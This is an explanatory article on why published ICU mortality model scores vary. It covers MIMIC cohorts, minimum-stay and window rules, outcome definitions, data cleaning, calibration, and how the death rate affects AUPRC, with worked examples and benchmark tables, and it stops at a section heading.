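# Why reported ICU mortality scores differ between studies: test-set bootstrapping, data splits and tuning in clinical machine learning

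## What is an ICU mortality model, and how is it scored?

An ICU mortality model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a patient in an intensive care unit (ICU) is to die, usually before leaving the hospital. It uses measurements that staff record early in the stay, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood test results, and gives a probability between 0 and 1. An early tool of this kind, the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS), dates from 1984 and is simple enough to work out by hand. Most newer models use machine learning, in which a program fits the formula to data from thousands of past patients whose outcomes are known.

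Researchers summarize a model's quality in one or two scores, which vary considerably between papers, even those that use the same public database. Some of the variation reflects differences in model quality, and some comes from how each team selected its patients, split its data and did its calculations. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell these causes apart.

### What the predictions are for

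An ICU that takes the sickest patients in a region will have a higher death rate than its neighbours, however good its care. To compare units fairly, managers use the standardized mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths in a unit divided by the number a model predicted for its patients. *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems* (Moralez, Amado and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit where 35% of patients died in a year and the model predicted 30%. The ratio is 0.35/0.30, or about 1.17, which means 17% more deaths than expected. However, a patient who transfers to another hospital counts as alive, so the ratio makes a unit that sends many patients elsewhere look better than it is.

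The same guide advises against using SAPS, or the similar APACHE score, to make decisions about individual patients. A 30% risk means that about 30 in a hundred similar patients are expected to die, but the scores do not predict well which of them will.

The other main use is to warn staff that a patient is getting worse, which requires running the model repeatedly as new measurements come in. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) lists early warning among the most mature uses of AI in intensive care. Older warning scores add up abnormal vital signs, while a learned model can also detect trends.

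Machine-learning models that predict death rarely reach clinical use, though. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies from a search spanning mid-2020 to mid-2024. Predicting mortality was the most common aim (33%) among the 1,238 studies that had not gone beyond development and validation. The other 25 had put a model into a working clinical environment, but none of them predicted mortality. The published score is therefore nearly all the evidence available for most of these models.

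### MIMIC: patients, admissions and stays

MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a series of public databases of intensive care records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers get access after taking a course on human research participants and signing a data use agreement. Of the 1,215 model-development studies in the review by Berkhout and colleagues, 562 (46%) used some version of MIMIC.

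MIMIC-II came out in 2010. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes its successor, which covers adults admitted to intensive care between 2001 and 2012. The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 2008 to 2022 and holds 94,458 ICU stays of 65,366 people. Because the periods overlap, MIMIC-IV is not an entirely new set of patients for a model trained on MIMIC-III. Researchers still build mortality models on both. *P-CAFE* (Kashani, Cohen and Shaham, 2025) predicts in-hospital death from MIMIC-III and chooses which measurement to look at next for each patient, while *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data* (2026) uses MIMIC-IV.

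The records are organized by patient, hospital admission and ICU stay. A patient may have several admissions, and an admission may include several ICU stays. Suppose a woman enters the hospital in March with pneumonia, goes to intensive care, moves to an ordinary ward, then gets worse and returns to intensive care. She recovers and goes home, but in October she is admitted to the ICU again with heart failure. The database gives her one patient number, two admission numbers and three stay numbers. The MIMIC-IV team merges consecutive transfers within intensive care into one stay, since these are often just changes of bed. It counts a return after a gap as a new stay because it had no reliable way to tell planned returns from emergencies, and it leaves researchers to decide how to handle these cases.

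The death rate in an ICU dataset depends on which deaths are counted and whether the rate is calculated per patient, admission or stay. MIMIC-III includes 38,597 patients aged 16 or over, with 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 ICU stays. For these patients, the death rate is 8.5% when counting ICU deaths per stay and 11.5% when counting hospital deaths per admission. Sometimes the available records determine the choice. *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model for a multi-registry intensive care unit benchmarking federated analysis* (2025) compared ICUs across two registries on ICU deaths, although the score it used, APACHE II, predicts hospital deaths, because one registry did not routinely hold hospital outcomes.

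To protect privacy, the MIMIC teams moved each patient's dates into the future by a random amount. A patient's dates all move by the same amount, so the time between two of their measurements stays correct, but the dates no longer show which of two patients came first. MIMIC-IV partly makes up for this with a three-year band for each patient, such as 2011 to 2013, from which a researcher can work out roughly when the patient received care.

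### A public benchmark

A shared database does not by itself make results comparable, because each team can still choose its own patients and its own version of the task. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019), in *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, tried to fix this. They published code that turns raw MIMIC-III into four standard prediction tasks with a common test set. In the mortality task, the model sees the first 48 hours of an ICU stay and predicts whether the patient will die before leaving the hospital. It makes this prediction once, at hour 48. (Another of the four tasks, closer to a bedside alarm, asks every hour whether the patient will die within the next 24.)

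The team started with more than 60,000 ICU stays. It dropped every admission with several ICU stays or with a transfer between units, because a death in the hospital is then hard to attribute to any one stay. Under this rule, it would keep the October stay of the woman in the example and drop both of her March stays. It also dropped patients under 18. The team calls the remaining 42,276 stays, from 33,798 patients, the root cohort. A cohort is the set of stays left after a study applies its inclusion and exclusion rules.

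Next, the team set aside 15% of the patients, 5,070 people with 6,328 stays, as a fixed test set. For the mortality task, it then removed stays that were shorter than 48 hours, had no recorded length, or had no measurements in the first 48 hours. This left 21,139 of the 42,276 stays, or half, and excluded patients who died on the first day or recovered quickly and left.

The result is 17,903 stays for developing models and 3,236 for testing them. Of all 21,139 stays, 2,797 (13.23%) ended in death. Harutyunyan and colleagues report 2,423 deaths among the development stays (13.5%) and 374 among the test stays (11.6%). That gap is about three standard errors, more than a random draw of patients would usually produce. Every mortality score on this benchmark depends on where a model ranks the 374 test stays that ended in death.

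The models use only 17 variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, glucose, oxygen saturation and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. For the simplest model, logistic regression, the team computed six statistics for each variable (such as the minimum, the mean and the number of measurements) over seven stretches of the 48 hours. This gives 17 × 7 × 6 = 714 numbers per stay, which the model combines in a weighted sum. The other models are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of neural network that processes the stay hour by hour and keeps a running memory of earlier hours.

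### Training, validation and test sets

A flexible model can nearly memorize the patients it learned from, so a good score on those patients is little evidence that it will predict well for new ones. Researchers therefore divide their data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and pick one, and they hold back the test set to score the finished model.

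Every method has settings that training does not determine, and researchers use a validation set to choose them. For logistic regression, Harutyunyan and colleagues had to choose the type and strength of the penalty that keeps the weights small. For the LSTMs, they had to choose the size of the memory, the number of layers and the dropout rate, which is the share of connections randomly switched off during training. They set aside 15% of the patients outside the test set as validation data, trained models with a grid of settings on the other 85%, and kept the settings that scored best on the validation patients. They reported a score on the test set only after choosing the settings, and had used that set sparingly during development. They ask others to use it as rarely as possible too, because repeatedly checking the test set while adjusting a model turns it into a second validation set.

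### AUROC and AUPRC, worked by hand

Studies of ICU mortality models mostly report two scores, and both depend only on how the model ranks patients by risk. The table sorts six invented patients, two of whom died, from highest to lowest predicted risk. Its last two columns give the precision and recall if a doctor flags every patient from the top of the list down to that row. Precision is the share of flagged patients who died, and recall is the share of all deaths that were among flagged patients.

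| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | died | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | survived | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | died | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| D | 0.15 | survived | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| E | 0.10 | survived | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| F | 0.05 | survived | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/2 = 1.00 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died ranked above a randomly chosen survivor. The curve plots recall against the share of survivors whom the doctor would flag by mistake, for every possible cut-off. In the example, the two patients who died, A and C, and the four survivors make eight pairs. Patient A ranks above all four survivors, which gives four correct pairs, and patient C ranks above D, E and F but below B, which gives three. The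 AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. A tie would count as half a pair. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Recall rises only when the doctor, moving down the list, reaches a patient who died, so only rows A and C add area. Each raises recall by 0.5 and adds an area of 0.5 times the precision in its row, for a total of 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83. Some programs instead join the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.79 for the same six predictions.

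The chance level of the AUPRC is the death rate, because about that share of patients flagged at random will die. On the benchmark's test set the death rate is 0.116, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is more than four times the chance level, though it may look poor to readers used to the AUROC.

### How the benchmark models scored

The benchmark's test set has 374 deaths and 2,862 survivors, so the AUROC summarizes about 1.07 million pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The scores below come from Harutyunyan and colleagues, who calculated the 95% intervals by resampling the test set.

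| Model | AUROC (95% interval) | AUPRC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SAPS | 0.720 | 0.301 |
| APS-III | 0.750 | 0.357 |
| OASIS | 0.760 | 0.311 |
| SAPS-II | 0.777 | 0.376 |
| Logistic regression | 0.848 (0.828–0.868) | 0.474 (0.419–0.529) |
| Standard LSTM | 0.855 (0.835–0.873) | 0.485 (0.431–0.537) |
| Standard LSTM, deep supervision | 0.856 (0.836–0.875) | 0.493 (0.438–0.549) |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 0.862 (0.844–0.881) | 0.515 (0.464–0.568) |
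| Channel-wise LSTM, deep supervision | 0.854 (0.834–0.873) | 0.502 (0.447–0.554) |
| Multitask standard LSTM | 0.861 (0.842–0.878) | 0.493 (0.439–0.548) |
| Multitask channel-wise LSTM | 0.870 (0.852–0.887) | 0.533 (0.480–0.584) |

The first four rows are traditional severity scores. A channel-wise LSTM processes each of the 17 variables separately before combining them. With deep supervision, training also penalizes errors in the model's predictions at earlier hours. A multitask model learns all four benchmark tasks at once.

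The big jump in the table is from SAPS-II to logistic regression, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the traditional scores use only the first 24 hours of data, while the learned models use 48. The paper also reports intervals for the traditional scores, but they are at most about 0.001 wide. That is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty of a test set with 374 deaths, so they must measure something else.

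The differences among the learned models are small. The best network beats logistic regression by 0.022 in AUROC, ranking about 23,500 more pairs correctly. Those pairs all reuse the same 374 deaths, so they provide less evidence than 23,500 independent pairs would. All the intervals in the AUROC column overlap one another, and the AUPRC intervals are nearly three times as wide. The team found most of the differences between its mortality models not significant and attributed this to the small test set.

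### What neither score measures

Neither the AUROC nor the AUPRC measures calibration, which is how well predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every hundred patients given a 10% risk die. The six invented patients have predicted risks that add up to 2.0, and two of them died, so the predicted total was correct. Halving every risk would leave the patients' order and both scores unchanged, but the total of predicted deaths would fall to one. If these six were a unit's whole intake, its standardized mortality ratio would rise from 1 to 2, and the unit would look dangerous because of an error in the model.

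The benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues includes an example of this. They sorted the test predictions into ten groups by predicted risk and plotted each group's average prediction against its actual death rate. The LSTMs looked reasonable, but logistic regression consistently overestimated the risk of death, despite a respectable AUROC of 0.848. A manager who used it to judge an ICU would get too low a ratio of actual to predicted deaths, which would make the unit look better than it was. The team notes that standard corrections can fix this after training. One of them, Platt scaling, passes all the predictions through a single smooth curve, which normally keeps their order and so leaves the AUROC unchanged. The team did not report a numerical measure of calibration.

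### The choices behind a score

Apart from the design of the model, a handful of choices go into every one of these scores, and papers often handle them badly or describe them poorly. Berkhout and colleagues assessed 1,103 model-development studies for risk of bias. On the analysis of the data they rated 42% at high risk and another 40% unclear, which leaves fewer than one study in five with an analysis they could call sound. The choices are these:

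- The cohort, together with the observation window (the stretch of the stay that the model may see) and the outcome. *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (2017), a parallel effort on MIMIC-III, takes only each patient's first admission and includes patients from the age of 15. Its mortality tasks include death in the hospital, death within two or three days, and death within 30 days or a year of discharge.
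- The split, meaning which cases go into the training, validation and test sets. Harutyunyan and colleagues divided by patient and fixed the result for everyone. Other teams can divide by admission, by stay or by date, and can draw a new test set for each paper.
- The tuning: how many settings a team tries, how hard it works on its own model compared with the rivals, and whether the test patients have any influence on the choice.
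- The calculation of the metric. The six patients above have an AUPRC of 0.83 or 0.79, depending on how a program connects the points.
- The method for uncertainty. Resampling the test set, as in the benchmark, shows how far the score of one finished model could shift with other test patients. A team that trains the model again on redrawn data, or divides the patients anew, gets an interval for a different quantity, and papers may print either one under the name "95% confidence interval".

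## How much do the choice of patients and the definition of the task change the score?

Of the choices that affect a score, the cohort has the best-documented effect. In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), three of the researchers behind MIMIC-III, tried to rebuild the patient groups in other teams' mortality papers from the text alone. They started from 328 publications that used MIMIC, found 27 with a mortality model, added nine from reference lists, and dropped eight that used waveforms, gave no AUROC or had criteria too complex to reproduce. The remaining 28 papers contained 38 experiments, since some papers tried several windows or outcomes.

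### Rebuilding 28 studies from their descriptions

For each experiment, the team selected stays from MIMIC-III by the paper's stated rules. It also applied four rules of its own, removing patients under 15, stays with no recorded heart rate or an incomplete admission record, organ donors, and stays under four hours. It trained the same two models each time: logistic regression and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Both models received simple inputs, such as the first, last, lowest and highest heart rate in the window. The team did not tune the models. It scored them by cross-validation, dividing the patients into five parts and using each part once as the test set.

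In half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the paper reported. The worst case was a 2015 study by Ghassemi and colleagues, which reported 10,202 patients. Applying its stated rules (over 18, more than 100 words of clinical notes, more than six notes) gave 21,969 patients. One of the best matches, 10,696 against a reported 10,066, was for a study by Hug and Szolovits, whose rules are described in part of a PhD thesis. Code had been shared for only three of the 28 papers.

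Of the two untuned models, gradient boosting matched or beat the published AUROC in 82% of cases and logistic regression did so in 64%. Johnson and colleagues say that the difficulty of reproducing the studies confounds this comparison. A rebuilt cohort with twice as many patients, for example, is a different test, so the results don't establish that the published models were poor. Many of the original papers also had another aim, such as finding groups of similar patients, and used mortality prediction only as a check.

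It is more useful to set aside the published scores and compare how the same model performs across the rebuilt cohorts. The table shows some of the 22 experiments on in-hospital death.

| Patients | Data window | Published AUROC | Rebuilt, gradient boosting | Rebuilt, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients, no missing data | First 24 hours | 0.822 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| PhysioNet 2012 set, stays of 48 hours or more | First 48 hours | 0.818–0.860 (four papers) | 0.846 | 0.827 |
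| Random subsample of adults | First 24 hours | 0.866 | 0.906 | 0.886 |
| Same subsample | First 48 hours | 0.799 | 0.923 | 0.903 |
| Same subsample | First 72 hours | 0.739 | 0.931 | 0.914 |
| Medical ICU, stays of 17 to 500 hours | Five hours, starting 17 hours before discharge or death | 0.880 | 0.933 | 0.911 |
| MIMIC-III benchmark, one ICU stay per admission | First 48 hours | 0.863 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
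| Patients with one hospital admission | Entire stay | 0.963 | 0.982 | 0.977 |

With the same type of input, gradient boosting scores range from 0.790 to 0.982 across cohorts. Within a single cohort, gradient boosting beats logistic regression by less than 0.03 in 20 of the 22 experiments. The choice of patients and window therefore changed the score far more than the choice between these two models.

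The task in the last row is the least useful, even though its score is the highest. If the window covers the entire stay, then for a patient who died in intensive care, the last blood pressure in the data is that of a dying person. The problem with the medical ICU row is subtler. Its window ends 12 hours before the patient leaves or dies, and staff can't identify that point when it arrives.

### When the death falls inside the window

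The three rows for the random subsample come from Caballero Barajas and Akella (2015). As the window grew from 24 to 72 hours, the published AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.739, while the rebuilt one rose from 0.906 to 0.931. At 72 hours they differ by 0.19, even though the two cohorts have the same stated rules and the same size (11,648).

The rise is easy to explain. The rebuild kept any stay of four hours or more, so the 72-hour window includes the final hours of a patient who died at hour 60, while the 24-hour window does not. The fall is harder to explain, and Johnson and colleagues don't try. It could occur if Caballero Barajas and Akella made predictions only for patients still in intensive care when the window closed. That would exclude the early deaths, and the remaining deaths would be further off and harder to predict. It is unclear from their stated rules (age over 18, a random subsample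 of fixed size) whether they did this.

The same mechanism probably explains much of the gap in the benchmark row, where the rebuild scored 0.941 against a published 0.863. This is an inference from the counts, and Johnson and colleagues do not discuss the case. They list two rules for the benchmark, age and a single ICU stay per admission, and compare their 45,493 stays with a reported 42,276. But 42,276 is the size of the benchmark's root cohort. The mortality task uses only the stays in that cohort that lasted 48 hours or more, which include 2,797 deaths. The rebuild's death rate of 10.54% implies about 4,800 deaths, roughly 2,000 more. Most of those extra deaths probably happened within 48 hours of admission, inside the window that the model learned from.

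Two other rebuilds allow a rough check, and the same code scored well below 0.941 on both. It reached 0.846 on the PhysioNet 2012 set, where every patient stayed at least 48 hours, though it had just 4,000 patients to learn from. It reached 0.876 on a larger cohort of 26,508 stays with a stated 48-hour minimum, where the task was to predict death within 30 days of leaving the ICU.

Short stays probably do not explain all of the difference, however. The rebuilt models also used more laboratory tests than the benchmark's 17 variables include, and better inputs can raise the score even when the patients are the same. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) used only stays of at least 48 hours from the newer MIMIC-IV. Its gradient boosting model, with 42 vital signs and laboratory tests, still reached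 0.90 to 0.91.

Their paper also gives an unusually complete account of who disappears under a 48-hour rule. Of 65,366 first ICU stays, 34,224 did not qualify:

- 31,292 patients left the ICU within 48 hours and survived to go home or elsewhere.
- 1,994 died in the ICU within 48 hours.
- 926 left the ICU within 48 hours and died later in the hospital.
- 12 had a missing length of stay or outcome.

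The 31,142 remaining stays had a death rate of 13.4%, or about 4,170 deaths, so the rule removes around two in five hospital deaths. It also removes most of the patients who were never in much danger. Both groups tend to be easy to rank, so leaving them out makes the task harder.

*Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* reports a similar effect in sepsis prediction. When the team excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of admission, all three models scored lower under the two more lenient definitions of sepsis. The paper attributes the higher scores those definitions gave before the exclusion largely to the patients they included.

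### Three minimum stays in one database

Researchers still disagree about the minimum length of stay. Three papers from August to October 2026 start from first ICU stays in version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV.

| Team | Minimum stay | Patients | Died in hospital | Window | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismukhamedova and colleagues | None | 65,366 | 11.0% (test patients) | First 6 hours | 0.897 (death within 30 days) |
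| Karim and colleagues | 24 hours | 51,598 | 10.3% | First 24 hours | 0.803 |
| Uddin and colleagues | 48 hours | 31,142 | 13.4% | First 48 hours | 0.90–0.91 (gradient boosting, later patients) |

*Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (2026) reports the lowest score. Karim, Kim and Jeong deliberately limited their model to routine bedside measurements and left out laboratory tests. A reader who compared only the AUROCs could easily attribute the low score to a weak algorithm instead.

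Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, argue against any minimum length of stay because an early warning should find patients who die soon after admission, and removing them would bias the sample towards survivors. Their cohort includes 369 patients who died by the sixth hour, when the window ends, so they also repeated the analysis without those patients.

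All three rules are defensible, because each suits the time at which its model makes a prediction. A model that runs at hour 48, for example, can only be used on patients who are still there. But if a study combines a long window with a short minimum stay, as the rebuilt cohorts seem to do, its score includes predictions that nobody could have made in time. *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* may have a mild form of this problem. Its 35,627 first admissions seem to include everyone who survived the first 24 hours, yet the team built inputs from the first 48 hours as well as the first 24. If so, deaths on the second day fall inside the 48-hour window.

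### Six hours of difference: a controlled test

Rebuilt cohorts differ in several ways at once, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one rule. *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) changed one rule and kept everything else the same. Its software, YAIB, converts five public ICU databases into a common format so that the same cohort rules, inputs and models run on each.

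YAIB's mortality task uses the first 24 hours of data to predict death in the ICU, whereas the MIMIC-III benchmark predicts death in the hospital. YAIB excludes patients under 18 and stays that have invalid admission or discharge times, last under six hours, have measurements in fewer than four separate hours, or have a gap of 12 hours or more without any measurement. For the mortality task, it also excludes stays under 30 hours. The extra six hours after the 24-hour window remove patients who were about to die or go home at the time of prediction. These rules keep 52,045 of 75,652 stays in MIMIC-IV but only 12,859 of 32,338 in HiRID, a database from Bern University Hospital.

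The team then lowered the minimum from 30 hours to 24 on HiRID. All five models tested improved, by 0.032 to 0.034 in AUROC and by 0.060 to 0.077 in AUPRC, though AUPRC also depends on the death rate, which may have changed with the cohort. In a second experiment, the team removed the historical features (the minimum, maximum, mean and number of each patient's measurements so far) from two models that cannot read a time series directly, logistic regression and LightGBM, a version of gradient boosting. The table compares these changes with the gaps between the best and worst of six model types on the unchanged task.

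| Comparison | Database | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum stay 30 → 24 hours, transformer (a neural network) | HiRID | 0.849 → 0.882 | 0.394 → 0.471 |
| Worst to best of six model types | HiRID | 0.840 to 0.849 | 0.369 to 0.406 |
| Without historical features, logistic regression | MIMIC-IV | 0.861 → 0.802 | 0.397 → 0.321 |
| Without historical features, LightGBM | MIMIC-IV | 0.877 → 0.859 | 0.442 → 0.401 |
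| Worst to best of six model types | MIMIC-IV | 0.861 to 0.877 | 0.397 to 0.442 |

On HiRID, a six-hour difference in the minimum stay changed AUROC more than three times as much as the choice among six models. A paper that replaced logistic regression with a transformer and also relaxed the minimum stay could therefore credit the transformer with an improvement that came mostly from the change in patients. The effect of removing the historical features varied more between databases. Logistic regression lost 0.059 in AUROC on MIMIC-IV but only 0.015 on the Amsterdam database, so a result of this kind from one hospital may not hold in another.

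An earlier benchmark on HiRID, by Yèche and colleagues, reported scores of up to 0.908 in AUROC and 0.610 in AUPRC, noticeably higher than those of van de Water and colleagues. According to van de Water and colleagues, matching the exclusion rules accounted for half of the difference, and the rest was probably due to additional inputs, above all drug use. In their own figures, however, matching the rules closed 56% to 79% of the AUROC gap, depending on the model, but only 29% to 36% of the AUPRC gap for four of the five models.

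Shared software makes such checks possible, but a reader still has to know which version of the task a paper used. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Jagd, DeVries and Winther, 2025) builds on YAIB and keeps its 30-hour rule. Jagd and colleagues acknowledge that their mortality scores are lower than those of similar studies, and point to differences in cohorts, task definitions and preprocessing, and to their decision not to aim for the top score. Their definition of the outcome is also unclear. They describe it as death during the hospital admission, but the death rates they list for MIMIC-IV (7.3%) and for eICU (5.5%), a database from 208 American hospitals, match those van de Water and colleagues give for death in the ICU.

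### Which deaths count

The score depends on the period in which deaths are counted as well as where they occur. Ismukhamedova and colleagues trained separate models to predict hospital death within 48 hours, 7 days and 30 days of ICU admission, using the same patients and the same first six hours of data. On their 9,806 test patients, the AUROC was 0.937 for 48 hours, 0.911 for 7 days and 0.897 for 30 days. Early measurements show clearer signs of a death in the next two days than of one in three weeks, which may follow from a complication that hasn't happened yet.

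In the rebuilds by Johnson and colleagues, the largest mismatches in death rates came from studies of death after discharge. Grnarova and colleagues reported that 3.7% of patients died within 30 days of leaving the hospital, but the rate in the rebuilt cohort was 16.4%. The difference of 12.7 percentage points is almost exactly the rebuilt cohort's hospital death rate, 12.5%. For similar studies of death within a year, Johnson and colleagues suspect that the original teams excluded patients who died in the hospital and didn't mention it because it seemed obvious. If the same happened here, the rebuild counted hospital deaths as deaths "within 30 days of discharge". Its AUROC was 0.959, against a published 0.858, but its task was much easier because its data window covered the entire stay.

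### Predicting at a random moment

All the tasks so far fix the time of prediction, usually at 24 or 48 hours, but a bedside monitor has to work throughout a patient's stay. Johnson and Mark (2017), in *Real-time mortality prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, designed a task for this purpose and compared it with the usual fixed-time task on the same 50,488 stays from MIMIC-III. They included readmissions and every stay of at least four hours, but excluded patients who had an order limiting treatment when they arrived.

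In the usual version of the task, gradient boosting received data from the first 24 hours and reached an AUROC of 0.927. In the real-time version, one random moment between admission and discharge was chosen for each stay, and the model received data from the four hours before it. For laboratory tests, which are less frequent, the window extended back another 24 hours. If doctors and family decided to limit treatment, the moment was chosen from the time before that order, so that the model would not learn to recognize the withdrawal of care. The real-time version reached an AUROC of 0.920 and an AUPRC of 0.665.

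The two AUROCs are close, but the tasks differ in ways that partly cancel out. The real-time model has far less data on vital signs, and its patients may not be newly admitted, but it often predicts from closer to the time of death. For a patient who dies in the ICU after ten days, the usual model predicts nine days before death, while a random moment in the stay is on average five days before. Johnson and Mark also tested their models at set times before death and found that the scores improved as death approached, although gradient boosting improved much less than the others. For that test, they counted patients who died more than 24 hours after leaving the ICU as survivors, which also makes the task easier.

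The score of 0.920 also doesn't quite describe a monitor that runs every hour. It uses one random moment per stay, so a patient who stayed two days counts as much as one who stayed twenty. An hourly monitor would make ten times as many predictions for the twenty-day patient, so its score would depend mostly on how well it ranked long-stay patients.

The first experiment also gives a rough measure of how difficult a cohort is. Severity scores such as SAPS-II are fixed formulas, so differences in training cannot change them. All four traditional scores in the benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues have a higher AUROC in the cohort of Johnson and Mark: SAPS rises from 0.720 to 0.758, APS-III from 0.750 to 0.784, OASIS from 0.760 to 0.774 and SAPS-II from 0.777 to 0.809. If both teams calculated the scores the same way, these increases of 0.01 to 0.04 come from including different patients,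 mainly those with short stays.

### Cleaning the records

Researchers leave some exclusions out of their cohort rules because they think of them as data cleaning. Raw ICU data does need cleaning. In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found a heart rate of 9,999,999 beats per minute in MIMIC-III. Removing 507 impossible values out of 1.16 million cut the standard deviation of heart rate from 9,291 to 24.

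The team tested eleven filters one at a time, mainly on MIMIC-III, using seven vital signs from the first 24 hours. Seven of the filters each remove impossible values for one vital sign, and another fills in missing values from neighbouring hours. The other three discard whole records if they have too much missing data: ten or more consecutive hours missing for any one vital sign, two or more consecutive hours without any measurement, or at least 10% of values missing. The team then trained a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, on each filtered dataset to predict hospital death and, separately, an ICU stay of more than three days.

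The effects differed between the two tasks, and the filters that discard whole records changed the mortality results most. This fits the other evidence, since a gap in the measurements may mean that the patient was in surgery or having a scan. The study doesn't show how much a filter changes AUROC, because Subedar and colleagues report accuracy and F1 (an average of precision and recall) instead. Both depend on the cut-off for calling a patient high-risk. With a death rate of around 10%, a model that predicts survival for everyone is about 90% accurate. The team also assigned cases to the five test parts by admission rather than by patient, so a patient with two admissions can be in both the training and test data.

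The paper also contradicts itself on the direction of the effect. It says that all the filters that discard records had a very negative impact on mortality prediction because they blurred the difference between patients who died and those who survived, but elsewhere it says that the 10% filter slightly raised accuracy and notably improved F1 by making the two groups more distinct. It also says that every version of the data was scored on the same patients, which is hard to reconcile with filters that delete patients. The study is therefore decent evidence that cleaning changes the task, but weak evidence on whether it makes prediction easier or harder.

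### What remains when the patients are the same

Four papers in the collection of Johnson and colleagues used the same set of 4,000 patients from the PhysioNet 2012 Challenge, a public competition, so the choice of patients should not explain differences in their scores. All four predicted death in the hospital from the first 48 hours of data, and they reported AUROCs of 0.818, 0.842, 0.846 and 0.860. The datasets may not match exactly, since two of the papers give a death rate of 13.85% and the rebuilt set has 14.35%, a difference of 20 deaths.

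The simple models look less impressive on these patients than they did overall. Untuned gradient boosting scored 0.846, which still matched or beat the scores in three of the four papers, but logistic regression scored 0.827 and beat only one. Four papers are a small sample, but this suggests that some of logistic regression's 64% success rate came from rebuilt cohorts that were easier to predict.

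Papers that used the same patients still report scores that differ by up to 0.042, which is more than the effect of YAIB's six-hour change. The spread must come from the inputs, the models, the tuning and the way each team divided its data, and probably also from chance. With 374 deaths, the benchmark's AUROC intervals extend about 0.02 to either side. A team that tested on a fifth of the PhysioNet set would have had only about 115 deaths, so its interval would probably be wider.

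## Why can the AUPRC differ when the ranking is equally good?

Two of the models described so far have nearly the same AUROC but very different AUPRCs. The multitask channel-wise LSTM in the MIMIC-III benchmark had an AUROC of 0.870 and an AUPRC of 0.533, while LightGBM on YAIB's MIMIC-IV task had 0.877 and 0.442. The AUPRC rises with the death rate even when the ranking is no better, and 11.6% of the stays in the LSTM's test set ended in death, against 7.3% in the YAIB task. The AUPRC also depends on which program calculates it.

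### How the death rate enters precision

Suppose a doctor flags every patient above some cut-off. The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of survivors flagged by mistake. If a share p of all patients die, the flagged patients who died make up p·TPR of all patients and the flagged survivors make up (1 − p)·FPR. Precision is the first group as a share of both:

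precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR. TPR is calculated only from the deaths and FPR only from the survivors, so p affects neither. Precision is calculated from both groups, so it depends on p. The table shows the same cut-off, with a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.05, applied to 10,000 patients at two death rates.

| | 13% die | 8% die |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged | 650 of 1,300 | 400 of 800 |
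| Survivors flagged | 435 of 8,700 | 460 of 9,200 |
| Precision | 650/1,085 = 0.60 | 400/860 = 0.47 |

The point on the ROC curve is the same in both columns, but at the lower death rate most of the flagged patients survive.

The AUPRC also falls when fewer patients die. Suppose a model's risk scores follow one bell curve among patients who died and another of equal width among survivors, spaced so that the ROC curve passes through the point in the table. The AUROC is then 0.88 at any death rate, but the AUPRC is about 0.59 at 13% mortality and 0.49 at 8%. Lowering the death rate from 11.6% to 7.3% reduces this model's AUPRC by about 0.10. The LSTM and LightGBM AUPRCs differ by 0.09, so the death rate alone could explain the whole gap, although the two tasks also differ in their patients, data windows and outcomes.

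Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated how the share of positive cases affects the AUROC and AUPRC. They created three classifiers of different skill and tested each on 10,000 cases, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive, repeating this 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUROC stayed constant across the three mixes, while its AUPRC changed drastically. At the same point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with 10% positives and 0.39 with 1%.

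These simulations change only the proportion of positive cases and keep the score distributions of positives and negatives fixed. Real cohorts seldom differ only in that proportion, because an exclusion rule such as a minimum stay usually changes the AUROC as well as the death rate.

### Does dividing by the chance level help?

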